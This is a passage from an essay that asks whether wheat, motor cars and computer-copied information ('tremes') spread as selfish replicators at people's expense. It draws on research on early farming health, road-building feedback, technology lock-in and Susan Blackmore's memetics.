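Farming seems to have harmed early farmers' health. Lord and colleagues mention bad teeth, shortages of vitamins and minerals, and new diseases from livestock, probably including measles, which most likely began as a cattle virus. The best evidence on height comes from Marciniak and colleagues, who in 2022 compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with predictions from each person's own DNA. Neolithic people, mostly early farmers, were 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected relative to earlier foragers. After an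 adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant.

Skeletons can also mislead, because a childhood illness marks the bones only if the child lives long enough for them to change. A cemetery full of marked bones may therefore hold people who survived illnesses that killed others. Most specialists still think that health got worse in many early farming communities, but the size of the decline is uncertain and varied from place to place.

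Farming could spread anyway if farmers raised more children. Page and colleagues tested this in 2016 among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, some of whom have settled and taken up cultivation. Settled Agta had more infections and lost more of their children, but women in settled camps gave birth often enough to end up with more surviving children.

The advantage can be small. Suppose a region has one farmer for every 99 foragers, and the number of foragers stays constant. If each farming couple raises 2.27 children to adulthood instead of 2, and a generation takes 25 years, the farming population grows by about 0.5% a year. After a thousand years there are almost 150 farmers for every 99 foragers, even if farming has made no one healthier or happier.

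### Did wheat domesticate people?

The journalist Michael Pollan, in *The Botany of Desire* (2001), compares the gardener to a bumblebee, much as Butler's professor compared the engineer to one. He suggests that agriculture could equally be something the grasses did to people to beat the trees. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the idea famous in *Sapiens*, which says that wheat domesticated people. A wild grass from the Middle East spread over much of the planet, while the people who cleared stones and carried water for it got bad backs and a poorer diet. The idea now often appears in stories about crops and human genes. Nautilus' *How Potatoes Shaped the Genes of the First People to Grow Them* (2026), a report on the Andean study, has the tagline "Who's domesticating who?"

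Boudry and Friederich's point about spaniels applies here. People planted wheat because it fed them, their numbers grew, and the larger population then needed wheat. Harari describes this himself, including how population growth kept people from returning to foraging. The claim that wheat domesticated people adds nothing to this explanation. It memorably expresses the fact that nobody chose the overall result, but population growth explains that too.

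The claim could still be literally true if the crop manipulated people, and some observations would distinguish manipulation from farming groups simply outgrowing others.

One piece of evidence is who carried the crops. If farmers outgrew everyone else, crops should usually have arrived with the farmers' descendants. This happened across most of Europe, where ancient DNA shows people of Anatolian ancestry moving in with the crops. If wheat manipulated people, foragers should have readily taken it up from their neighbours even where it didn't increase their numbers. Adoption alone wouldn't prove manipulation, since foragers might have taken up wheat because it helped them. Stronger evidence would be a crop that kept spreading among people who left fewer surviving children because of it. The Agta results are some evidence against manipulation.

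The crop's own features are a better guide, especially when compared with those of weeds. In rice paddies that farmers weed by hand, barnyard grass has evolved to look like young rice, so weeders miss it. This disguise is fully selfish, because it helps the plant spread by fooling weeders and reduces farmers' harvests. It should also lose its advantage where farmers stop weeding by eye. Wheat's tough ears and large grains are different because they give harvesters more food.

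### The dispute over the word

Lord and colleagues want to remove the usual idea of control from the definition of domestication. They point out that between 76% and 83% of dogs live outside direct human control, and that wild junglefowl moved into rice fields more than 500 years before chickens became part of people's diet. They define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an environment that people have made, and call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself anywhere else. By that definition wheat can't have domesticated people, because the term applies only to nonhumans. Bed bugs do count as domestic, so knowing that a population depends on people isn't enough to tell who benefits.

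Purugganan (2022) argues in *What is domestication?* that domestication requires a specialised mutualism in which one species controls another's fitness to gain resources or services. Ants that farm fungus can therefore count as domesticators. He also questions whether humans are themselves domesticated.

In 2026, Kosovsky and colleagues published a comment objecting to recent attempts at a universal definition of domestication. In their invited reply, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) mostly discuss Lord and colleagues' scheme. They agree that human control and usefulness are bad criteria, but think the scheme is too complicated and merely renames degrees of mutualism. Spengler remembers seeing cats deep in the forests of upstate New York before coyotes returned there, and he and Oliveira object that under Lord and colleagues' rule, protecting coyotes makes cats more domesticated. They also say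 the scheme leaves out body lice, but it includes body lice and leaves out head lice. Specialists still use the language of exploitation too, as in the subtitle of Spengler's 2025 book, *How Plants Evolved to Exploit Humanity*. None of the definitions settles whether wheat gained at people's expense, which depends on the evidence about health, children and crop traits.

### Five questions for wheat

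1. What do people copy? They sow seeds, which contain the plant's genes, and they teach their children when to sow and how to thresh. Both have lineages, and wheat needs both.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? Yes, and the shift to tough ears is unusually well documented.
3. Who selects, and for what? For most of the history of farming, harvesters selected without planning to. Modern breeders do plan, and in the twentieth century they gave wheat shorter stalks so that heavy ears wouldn't topple it.
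4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? Their habits certainly did. They built permanent houses and granaries, and had larger families to feed. The genetic changes are real, but there is little evidence that they led to more wheat or more cows.
5. Could people stop it? Some early farmers may have. Evershed and colleagues note that in prehistoric Finland, changes in climate may have sent people back to hunting, gathering and fishing. Today a country could replace wheat with rice or potatoes, at some expense, but the world couldn't give up farming without mass starvation.

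### From crops to machines

Dependence is the most direct parallel with machines. A technology that lets a population grow becomes hard to abandon, even if its first users would have been fine without it and no generation chose to depend on it. Machines can also change how people live, as crops did. Farmers rearranged their homes, their working year and their landscape around a few grasses, most of it long before selection could have changed their genes much.

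Two things don't carry over. A grain of wheat carries its own genes, so plants go on evolving in a field whatever the farmer intends, and weeds evolve against the farmer's wishes. A tractor left in the same field just rusts, because its design, like the steam engine's, stays with the people who make it. (Software that copies itself is a partial exception.)

Human genes also change far too slowly to keep up with machines. Evershed and colleagues estimate the advantage of the lactase variant at between 1.1% and 1.7% per generation, which is strong selection by human standards. Even at 1.7%, a variant carried on 10% of chromosomes would reach only about 10.6% after four generations, about a century. Few machines stay in use that long without a redesign. If machines change people in ways that lead to more machines, almost all the changes will be in skills, habits, laws and buildings, which people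 can develop within one lifetime and sometimes undo.

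## The motor car and the things people build for it

A petrol engine gives useful power only within a narrow range of speeds, so a car needs a gearbox. Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?* credits Emile Levassor with the first workable one, in 1891, which he called brutal but effective. Cars also need paved roads, refineries, filling stations and somewhere to park. Butler complained that people spend their lives tending machines, and with the car one could go further and say that people build tools mainly to serve other tools.

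The economist W. Brian Arthur gives a general account of such chains in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argues that every technology combines parts that are themselves technologies, and that inventors make new ones by recombining existing ones. The jet engine, for example, combined compressors and turbines, which already existed, and could not have come from small changes to a piston engine. Each new technology also creates a need for others. AI data centres, for instance, now need power plants. These needs can also disappear one after another, as when cars replaced horses and blacksmiths lost their work, followed by anvil makers.

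None of this shows that the tools benefit rather than the people, since drivers also need the petrol their cars run on. Finding out whether people lost control of the chain requires knowing who gained at each step.

### Who wanted the roads, the petrol and the parking

In the United States, cyclists campaigned for better roads before there were cars, and farmers wanted better roads for getting crops to the railway. Drivers later paid for much of the road building through fuel taxes, which Oregon introduced in 1919 and every other state adopted within about ten years. Petrol began as a by-product of making lamp oil. Refiners had trouble selling it, so the car helped them as well as drivers.

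Suburbs are also older than the car. Trams and railways produced the early ones, but cars and highways let many more families have a house with a garden. The economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated in 2007 that each new highway through an American central city reduced the city's population by about 18%. People who moved out mostly got what they wanted, but those too young, old or poor to drive often found it harder to get around.

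Parking rules are the part of this history that looks most like a replicator. From the 1920s, and especially after the Second World War, American cities required new buildings to include a minimum number of parking spaces. The rules pleased drivers, and residents who didn't want newcomers parking on their street, while people without cars helped to pay for the spaces through higher rents and prices. Donald Shoup found that planners often copied their requirements from other cities, or based them on surveys of busy suburban sites where parking was free. The rules then kept parking free and plentiful, so more people drove, and the next survey found demand that seemed to justify the rules.

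Cities copy the text of zoning rules, and parking minimums help to produce the evidence in their own favour. But nobody seems to have shown that this makes stricter versions spread faster than lenient ones. Cities can also repeal the rules, as Buffalo, New York, did in 2017 and many others have done since.

### More road, more driving

Researchers have measured the link between roads and driving much more carefully. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) compared the length of interstate highway lanes in 228 American metropolitan areas with the distance people drove on them in 1983, 1993 and 2003.

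Cities with more highway have more driving, but this may be because governments build highways where they expect traffic. To test whether highways themselves increase driving, Duranton and Turner used three old maps to predict where highways would be: a 1947 plan for the interstates, the railway lines of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. The explorers could not have known where people would want to drive 150 years later, so if their routes still predict driving after allowing for population and geography, the likely reason is that highways follow them.

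Their preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.03, with a standard error of 0.11, so 10% more highway leads to about 10.3% more driving on it. New lanes make driving quicker, and people drive more until the congestion returns. Duranton and Turner give rough ranges for where the extra driving comes from:

- more driving by households: 9–39%
- more trucks and other commercial traffic: 19–29%
- people moving to the area: 5–21%
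- traffic from other roads: 0–10%

They also found no evidence that extra buses reduce driving, which makes sense if other drivers fill any space that bus passengers leave.

For a loop, more driving must also lead to more roads, and here the evidence is weak. The estimate from the old maps is higher than the 0.86 from a simple comparison, which suggests that governments tended to put highways where demand for travel was lower. (The differences between the two methods weren't always statistically significant.)

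On average, the length of interstate lanes rose by 12% between 1983 and 2003, while driving on them rose by 105%. At an elasticity of 1.03, the extra lanes account for about 13% more driving, so most of the growth had other causes. Even if the growth in driving was the only reason for the new lanes, each 10% of extra driving led to just 1.6% more road. The feedback between driving and road building would then enlarge an initial increase in either by about a fifth. This feedback may have been stronger in the 1950s and 1960s, when fuel taxes paid for most of the interstate network.

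But even a strong feedback loop between roads and driving wouldn't make roads replicators. A river cuts its bed deeper, and the deeper bed carries more water, but no variants of the river compete to be copied. Roads and driving likewise increase each other without such competition. To show selection, someone would have to find that one kind of road, perhaps the six-lane ring road, led cities to build more of that kind than of the alternatives because of a feature the new roads inherited.

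### Car models as lineages

Car models have variants, and researchers can date them. Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, took the makes, models and production years of American cars and trucks from eBay's parts finder. Their list has 3,575 models from 172 manufacturers between 1896 and 2014. They counted a model's first production year as its birth and its last as its death. They then fitted a birth–death model of the kind palaeontologists use for fossils to estimate how many new car models appeared each year per existing model, what fraction disappeared, and when those rates changed.

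Both rates fell about fourfold over the period. Deaths have outnumbered births since the 1980s. At 2014 rates, the 135 surviving models would produce about 14 new ones a year and lose about 16.

Gjesfjeld and colleagues then tested three possible influences on the rates. The number of models already on sale, which they used as a measure of competition, explained the data far better than oil prices or economic growth did. They take this as strong evidence that competition shaped the diversity of cars. But in their best-fitting model, birth and death rates both fall as the number of car models on sale rises. Competition should reduce births, but it should also increase deaths. Gjesfjeld and colleagues suggest that a few dominant designs emerged after the Second World War, and that manufacturers then launched fewer short-lived experiments. That is plausible, but it is a different process from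 rival models driving one another off the market.

Steam locomotives may be a better place to look for that. The University of Kansas' *Extinction of steam locomotives derails assumptions about biological evolution* (2023) reports that the palaeontologist Bruce Lieberman and his colleague Luke Strotz used the locomotives' history to study extinction through competition because it contains details that the fossil record mostly lacks.

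The car study doesn't construct a family tree. It identifies each model by its name, which can outlast every part of the original design. Today's Chevrolet Suburban shares little with the 1935 vehicle except its name and general purpose. The study also doesn't count copies, so a model that sold a few hundred cars has the same weight as the Ford Model T, which sold about 15 million.

A family tree of cars would be misleading, because designers copy from any rival they like and the branches of an ordinary family tree don't rejoin. In 1912 Cadillac combined features of petrol and electric cars by introducing an electric starter, which gave petrol cars a battery and an electric motor. Electric cars then lost one of their main advantages, which was that nobody had to crank them by hand.

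"Descent" can still be clear if it refers to parts, such as a starter whose design goes back to Cadillac's. The car as a whole then has dozens of parents. Biologists have a similar problem with bacteria, which pass genes to unrelated neighbours, so they often trace each gene's history separately. Selection can work on parts too, but measuring it would require records of each model's features and sales.

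### How luck can pick a winner

Lock-in can begin with luck alone. Suppose two identical products start with one user each, and every newcomer picks a product with probability equal to its share of users. Mathematicians describe this as drawing balls from an urn. After two newcomers, the first product has one, two or three users, each with probability 1/3. For example, it has three users only if both newcomers choose it, which has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

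The pattern continues. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, shows that after $n$ newcomers the probability that the first product has exactly $k$ users is

$$\binom{n}{k-1}\,\frac{(k-1)!\,(n-k+1)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

for every $k$ from 1 to $n+1$. The fraction on the left is the probability of one particular order of choices, and the binomial coefficient counts the orders. In the long run the share settles down, but it can settle anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. So one product ends above 90% in a fifth of histories, although the two are identical. Early luck matters most. If each product starts with 100 users instead of one, the final share is usually between 43% and 57%.

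*Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) points out that the urn produces exactly the same pattern of results as a world without imitation, in which one product has a fixed appeal that chance set at the start. We therefore can't tell from a single sales record whether the winner was lucky or better. We would need several independent markets or some other measure of quality.

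The simple urn rarely produces a near-monopoly, but stronger imitation does. If each newcomer asks three existing users and follows the majority, a product with 60% of the users attracts about 65% of the newcomers, and one product eventually takes over. In 1983, Arthur and two mathematicians, Ermoliev and Kaniovskii, studied a general urn that covers such cases. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) notes that others had discovered this urn independently.

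Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gave an economic reason for the imitation. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable as more people adopt them, because engineers gain experience or users benefit from compatibility.

In his model, some buyers naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each buyer values their favourite at 5 units more than the alternative, and each new user adds 1 unit to a technology's value. At first, people buy their favourites. But once A is more than five users ahead, even the people who like B buy A, and B never sells again. With equal numbers of both kinds of buyer, one technology gets that far ahead after 36 purchases on average. If each new user instead lowers a technology's value, the two technologies share the market.

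Lock-in can also leave buyers worse off even when chance plays no part. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each previous user, and B is worth 9 plus 0.3 for each. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 100 purchases, A is worth 20 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 39 if those 100 people had bought it instead. A small subsidy for B would now achieve nothing, because B has no users and is still worth only 9.

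Arthur assumes that nobody owns the technologies and that buyers don't look ahead. A company that owned B might foresee the 39 and sell at a loss until B caught up. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption eventually level off. These limits matter when estimating how often lock-in happens, but the model shows that it can happen to people who choose sensibly. According to IIASA, the research institute that issued the working paper, getting it published took six years and 14 rewrites. It appeared in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

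### QWERTY

The keyboard is the most famous alleged example. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s, and the usual story is that he wanted to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, that the layout outlived its purpose because typists learned it, so employers bought it, so more typists learned it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and Arthur repeats a report that it is 35% faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

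Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the story in their 1990 paper *The Fable of the Keys*. They argued that the navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 government study, which found no advantage in retraining typists, and ergonomic research that put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at a few per cent.

The dispute depends on the size of the speed advantage. Someone who spends 100 hours retraining to type 35% faster recovers the time after fewer than 400 hours of typing. With a 5% gain, it takes about 2,100 hours, and many people would reasonably choose not to retrain. Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about speed, since the large estimates come from the weakest evidence. Most computers now let people change layout for free without affecting anyone else, and few do. But David could still be right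 that early chance events chose QWERTY from several layouts that were about equally good.

QWERTY has no selfish trait in either account, because nothing about the layout would make it spread if only 1% of typists used it today.

### Was petrol lucky?

According to the Richmond Fed, steam and electric cars were ahead of petrol in 1900. Arthur thinks petrol may have won because of a small lead it gained between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol variants were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and mass production increased the lead. Arthur cites engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been preferable if it had been developed equally.

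The economic historian James Foreman-Peck disagrees in *'Technological lock-in' and the power source for the motor car* (1996). He argues that the choice of engine depended on resources and capital, not chance. For example, America's plentiful oil and water encouraged the early use of steam engines that were cheap to buy but used a lot of fuel. Petrol also won in every major market, which is some evidence against chance, since separate markets should have produced different winners. But the markets weren't fully separate, because manufacturers exported cars and copied foreign designs.

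### Deaths, and the people who defended the car

The World Health Organization's 2023 road safety report estimates that traffic crashes killed 1.19 million people in 2021. Crashes are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, and more than half of the dead were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

This is a serious harm, but not yet a selfish trait, because cars don't spread by killing people. Heaviness comes closer to being one, because as heavy cars become common, light ones become more dangerous to drive, which gives people a reason to buy heavy ones. In 2014 the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47%. But buyers of heavy cars do get protection, while endangering other people, so competition between drivers explains the spread of heavy cars without any appeal to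 the car's own interests.

People also organised to defend the car. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how manufacturers, dealers and motoring clubs changed what Americans thought streets were for. In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati petitioned for devices to limit cars to 25 miles an hour. The local car trade campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Motoring groups also helped to popularise "jaywalker", an insult for people who crossed the road in the wrong place, and blame for collisions shifted towards pedestrians. Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because millions of Americans wanted cars and bought them. But where lobbying did matter, calling the car a selfish replicator would hide the people responsible, just as it would for the printer that rejects other firms' ink.

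Governments can also reduce the deaths without giving up cars. In 2022 Americans were about six times as likely to die on the roads as Norwegians, who also live in a rich country where most households have a car.

### Replacing the engine

Electric cars test whether people can replace an entrenched design. They made up more than a fifth of new cars worldwide in 2024, and almost half in China, according to the International Energy Agency, which includes plug-in hybrids in its count. In Norway, nearly nine in ten new cars that year were fully electric. Norway had exempted them from taxes that make petrol cars very expensive, which fits Arthur's prediction that dislodging a locked-in technology takes a large push. Batteries also became much cheaper, partly because manufacturers had spent years improving them for phones and laptops.

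Gjesfjeld and colleagues predicted that electric and hybrid models would diversify rapidly over three to four decades. They started from 28 models in 2014, and their estimated birth and death rates, if constant, imply about 90 by 2023. The International Energy Agency counted nearly 600 electric models that year, although the two counts may be based on different definitions of a model. Michael Alfaro, a member of the team, expected many of the new models to disappear as competition increased, according to *Technique from biology helps explain the evolution of the American car* (2016).

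The switch to electric cars shows that a century of filling stations, mechanics and drivers' habits couldn't protect the petrol engine from a rival with enough support. But the roads, car parks and suburbs are still there, and they suit electric cars just as well. The switch doesn't prove that petrol won by luck in 1900, because batteries were poor then and are good now.

### Five questions for the car

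1. What do people copy? Designers copy parts and features, manufacturers keep model names going, and cities copy parking rules. Each has its own lineage.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? For some features, such as the electric starter, clearly yes. For whole models, we know when they appeared and disappeared but much less about why.
3. Who selects, and for what? Buyers select for price, comfort and their own safety, and governments select among roads and rules, often under pressure from the car trade. The pedestrians who bear much of the risk have little say in which cars sell.
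4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? They learn to drive, move to places where they need a car and vote for roads. The evidence that roads lead to more driving is strong, but there is much less evidence that driving leads to more roads.
5. Could people stop it? They can replace the engine, and they can repeal parking rules. Giving up cars altogether would be far more expensive, especially in suburbs built around them. A household there can't easily do without a car if there is no bus, even if everybody on the street would prefer one. What stops them is sunk costs and the need to act together, and a city can do something about both by running buses and allowing shops and flats near the stops.

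## Susan Blackmore's third replicator

People copied steam engines and parking rules, but the British psychologist Susan Blackmore argues that computers now copy digital information with less and less human help, which makes that information a new kind of replicator. She calls it the third replicator, after genes and memes. If she is right, she has found something Butler's argument lacked, because machines tend to stay useful while people pick the useful ones, but nothing guarantees this once machines do the picking.

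### From genes to memes

Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* to show that genes aren't the only possible replicators, and Blackmore built a theory of human origins on the idea in *The Meme Machine* (1999). In her account, anything people imitate is a meme, including songs, recipes, religions and ways of chipping stone.

Blackmore's story starts with an ape whose genes gave it a brain that could imitate. Once some apes had useful skills, others did better if they could copy them, so genes for copying well became more common. Better copying meant there were more skills to copy, which made copying well even more valuable. She calls this process memetic drive, and *The Third Replicator* (Blackmore, 2009) credits it with language, art, music and religion as well as the size of the human brain.

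Many researchers who study how genes and culture evolve together would accept much of this, but they disagree with her about who benefits. The biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1981 that genes keep culture on a leash, meaning culture can't stray too far from what helps people reproduce. Blackmore compares memes to parasites that later became partners. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, and she thinks this burden could have killed off our ancestors.

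But in her own account, genes for bigger brains spread because their carriers left more descendants, which is ordinary natural selection in a population with many skills worth copying. The parasite comparison adds something only if imitation left people worse off than if none of them had imitated, and nobody has found a way to measure this.

The most relevant experiments compare children with other apes. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2024) describes studies in which a demonstrator opened a box containing a reward, using some actions that helped and some that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both children and chimpanzees copied the actions fairly accurately. When it was transparent and they could see which actions were useless, the chimpanzees left those actions out, but the children kept copying them. In a later study, children aged three to five readily copied useless actions, but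 none of 46 bonobos did.

Blackmore thinks this habit is hard to explain as a benefit to the children, and easy to explain if memes spread best among people who copy everything. But copying an experienced person in full is often sensible, because children and adults often can't tell which steps matter. People who eat bitter cassava, for example, grate, soak and cook it to remove cyanide, and a cook who skipped the steps that looked pointless could slowly poison her family. The experiments are therefore compatible with Blackmore's theory, but they don't show whether the habit benefits the children or the memes.

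The witch trials of early modern Europe, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people, are a better example of a selfish meme. Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry, who also co-wrote *The Selfish Machine?*, studied the large hunts in the German city of Trier. Blackmore reports that they found the trials were slow and expensive, the persecutors didn't profit, and everyone involved suffered. People believed that witches flew to secret gatherings, so interrogators had a reason to demand the names of others who had been there, and each name could lead to another trial. If Hofhuis and Boudry are right that everyone suffered, the idea of secret gatherings helped the belief in witches spread at its believers' expense.

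Studies like this are rare. In *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010), a chapter she submitted in 2007, Blackmore admits that there was "no thriving science of memetics".

### From memes to tremes

Writing that chapter, which is about culture on other planets, persuaded Blackmore to distinguish memes from the information that machines copy. She had previously used one word for both, on the grounds that "a false distinction is worse than none". She changed her mind because she saw a pattern in how replicators begin. Genes built apes, which became machinery for copying memes. People then used their memes to build computers, which became machinery for copying digital information.

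The second change was gradual. Writing made words last longer than speech, but scribes still had to copy them. Printing presses took over the copying, while people still wrote the books and chose which to reprint. Search engines then took over some of the choosing.

Blackmore presented the idea in a 2008 TED lecture. Her summary on the web page *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes* includes an alternative to the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy could contact us. Her version, for which she had no figures, multiplies the number of planets by the fractions that acquire a first, a second and a third replicator. She includes the third because she thinks a planet can't send signals into space without it.

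Blackmore named the new replicator "temes", short for technological memes, but people confused the word with "team". She tried "thremes" and "tremes", went back to "temes" in 2013, and switched to "tremes" in 2014, calling the change "a little memetic experiment" to see which word did better.

### Who does the copying, varying and selecting?

Blackmore's criterion for a third replicator, in *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* (2009), is that machines must do all of the copying, varying and selecting. Printing presses and photocopiers do only one or two of these. In the online discussion of her 2010 essay, *Temes*, the roboticist Alan Winfield asked for a proper definition, and she suggested "information copied, varied and selected by machine".

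Winfield had a candidate for the third replicator in his own laboratory, a group of robots that could imitate one another's behaviour for about an hour and a half before their batteries ran out. Their sensors were imperfect, so the copies varied, and each robot's program selected which of the observed behaviours to perform. Blackmore wasn't sure whether to count them, because another of her definitions covered only digital information.

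Her favourite example was Google, which copies information, selects from it and combines the selections in new ways. But these steps don't form a lineage, because the results page for one search isn't the parent of the next, although past searches do affect later rankings. For evolution to occur, machines would have to copy, vary and select the same information repeatedly. In *Memes and the Singularity* (2009), the neurologist Steven Novella makes the related objection that the cycle of information isn't complete without people, who give it a context and a use.

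People still do a lot of the work in ordinary cases:

| | Copying | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopied page | The machine copies it when someone presses the button | The machine blurs it slightly, and people make any deliberate changes | People decide which pages to copy again |
| File on a server | Computers copy it, often in automatic backups | People edit it, or run programs that do | People decide what to keep, or write rules for deleting old files |
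| Recommendation feed | Servers send a post to more screens | Mostly the people who write or film the posts | Software ranks the posts, using a goal the company sets and a record of what people watched |
| Text from a language model | Servers copy it, and people paste and publish it | The model, partly through random choices between likely words | Mostly people, who keep some outputs and discard the rest, though software filters some text |

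The feed and the language model each come close to completing the cycle but lack different parts of it, so combining them could complete it. If a program generated videos, posted them, and based its next batch on whichever ones the feed had promoted, machines would do all three jobs for a single lineage of videos. Blackmore's example of automatically generated spam websites resembles this. But the feed would still respond to what people watched.

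Machines can copy, vary and select designs under firm human control. NASA engineers used an evolutionary program to design an antenna for small satellites that launched in 2006. The program copied designs, altered the copies at random, tested them in simulation and kept the best. The process met Blackmore's 2010 definition in full, but the engineers were still breeding antennas, because they had written the test and could stop the program whenever they liked.

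Her 2024 definition excludes the antenna by adding that tremes must be independent of human control. It also seems to exclude Google, whose engineers decide how its search engine ranks pages. Ilya Nosyrev, commenting on the 2010 essay, gave a better example: irrelevant web pages that reach the top of the search results because they contain the right keywords in the right places. Such a page is a bit like the barnyard grass that weeders mistake for rice. But people usually write these pages to make money, so the pages serve their owners, just as the printer that rejects other firms' ink serves its manufacturer.

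### Are people becoming keepers of tremes?

Blackmore expects tremes to reshape the brain as memes did. She argues that memes turned apes into better imitators, and that tremes are now turning people into better operators of digital machinery. Her examples are people who work all day copying and transmitting digital information, children who learn to read very young, and adults who take drugs to concentrate or to sleep less. In *The Third Replicator*, she compares people to mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and descend from free-living bacteria that other cells absorbed. Similarly, people would run the power stations and repair the machines.

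In the same essay, Blackmore also lists what people get in return, including entertainment, quick answers and relief from tedious work, and calls this "a deal we are not likely to turn down". But if people accept the deal because it is a good one, their ordinary choices explain why the machines spread.

Researchers have measured some of the changes she mentions. Brain scans show that learning to read alters how part of the visual system responds to writing, even in people who learn as adults. But children learned to read long before computers existed. To support Blackmore's claim, someone would have to find a particular kind of digital information that changed people's habits, show that the new habits led to more copies of it, and rule out that people simply found it useful. Nobody seems to have done this. Memetic drive was also supposed to work on genes, which change too slowly to keep up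 with computers.

No one seems to have measured how much information meets her criterion, either. In 2010 she guessed that the amount was tiny but growing, and asked whether an expert could find out how much storage space it took up. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, Blackmore (2014) says she doesn't know whether any such information exists. She adds that by definition people wouldn't know about it, except through the energy and computing resources it used.

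Blackmore's idea could be tested without reading any files, because engineers can record which program created, copied or deleted each one. An audit of a large data centre could look for files that descend from other files with no human involvement. Finding none would count against her idea, unless the information is defined as undetectable, in which case no result could. Blackmore wrote in 2010 that the real test would be whether her idea led to useful, testable predictions.

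In *Dangerous Memes*, Blackmore suggests that memes, like parasites, may be more harmful when they spread between unrelated people than when families pass them on. If so, habits that people pick up from strangers online should on average do them more harm than habits they learn from their parents. Researchers could test this, although parents also choose what to teach, which would produce the same pattern even if the suggestion is wrong.

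### Wilkins on DNA and Sperber on stars

Wilkins was replying to Blackmore's 2009 article when he complained that culture contains very few replicators. He also thinks that talk of replicators gives DNA too much credit, because DNA can't copy itself without a cell and an environment. He once watched someone isolate DNA for a school project, and it sat in the test tube as white goo. In Evolving Thoughts he prefers Jim Griesemer's term "reproducer", meaning a material thing that gives rise to others like itself through a process of development. He doubts that a third replicator would be a great milestone, since every new species is a new way for physical objects to evolve.

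Blackmore replies that some memes are discrete and some form lineages. She also says that memes were only ever supposed to be another example of information that varies and undergoes selection as it passes from one holder to the next, not to be just like genes.

Computer files, unlike backwards caps, are made of discrete symbols, but a file on an unplugged drive can't copy itself any more than DNA in a test tube can. Copying it takes electricity, a working computer and usually somebody who wants the file. The word "reproducer" is useful because it includes this machinery and the people who maintain it. A reproducer can still have selfish traits, since it can multiply at the expense of whoever looks after it.

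The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a different problem in 2000. If one person copies a scribble, the next person copies the copy, and so on, the drawings look less like the original each time. But if the first drawing is a slightly wonky five-pointed star, the later ones tend towards a normal star, because people recognise the shape and draw their own version. Sperber thinks most culture spreads like the star, and that something people rebuild from what they already know isn't a replicator.

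Dawkins drew the opposite conclusion, that recognising familiar shapes makes copying more accurate. Boudry distinguishes evoking an idea that somebody already has from using what they know to extract a new one. For example, a reader may know every word in a story but not what happens in it. Blackmore accepts the distinction and thinks many cases fall in between.

This works better for stories than for drawings of stars, because if everyone who sees a wonky star draws a regular one, the wonkiness isn't heritable and selection can't act on it. A computer copies a wonky star and a scribble equally well, so Sperber's objection doesn't apply to files, but it may apply to language models. When a model retells a story, it writes a new text using patterns from its training, and could easily replace an odd detail with a more familiar one.

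### Does exact copying help?

Naomi Most, a commenter sympathetic to Blackmore, pointed out that if machines copy nearly everything perfectly, and a program with errors won't run, it isn't clear where useful variation would come from. She speculated that machines might eventually produce their own improvements.

Blackmore agrees that perfect copying alone would prevent evolution, but programs can also introduce changes by design. Her article *It's too late to give machines ethics*, which Adom Online carried, mentions programs that mix parts of other programs, and *Gene and Meme* mentions algorithms that make random changes. The antenna program shows that this approach can work.

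She also points out that it is better to copy instructions than products. If Frances learns to make fig pudding by watching Frederick ruin one, she may copy his mistakes, but she can avoid them by working from his recipe. Digital files make this kind of copying easy.

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 why accuracy matters so much. Suppose the best version of something leaves $w$ times as many copies as its altered versions, and a fraction $Q$ of its copies are exact. If errors never reverse themselves, selection can preserve the best version only if

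$$wQ > 1, \qquad Q=(1-u)^L$$

where $L$ is the number of parts and $u$ is the chance of an error in each. For a dance with 100 steps and a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, $Q$ is about 0.37. The best version then has to spread more than 2.7 times as fast as the others just to survive. A one-megabyte file has eight million bits. If a computer gets one bit in a thousand trillion wrong, an advantage of about eight billionths is enough. (Real dancers do better than the formula suggests because they notice mistakes and correct them, as people do with stars.)

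Exact copying makes Blackmore's case for inheritance much stronger for tremes than for memes. It makes variation harder to explain, because accidental changes are rare and mostly break programs, so people or other programs have to supply the useful ones. It doesn't help her case for selection. An office computer may back up a spreadsheet perfectly every night for years, but only because somebody in the office wants the spreadsheet.

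### Five questions for tremes

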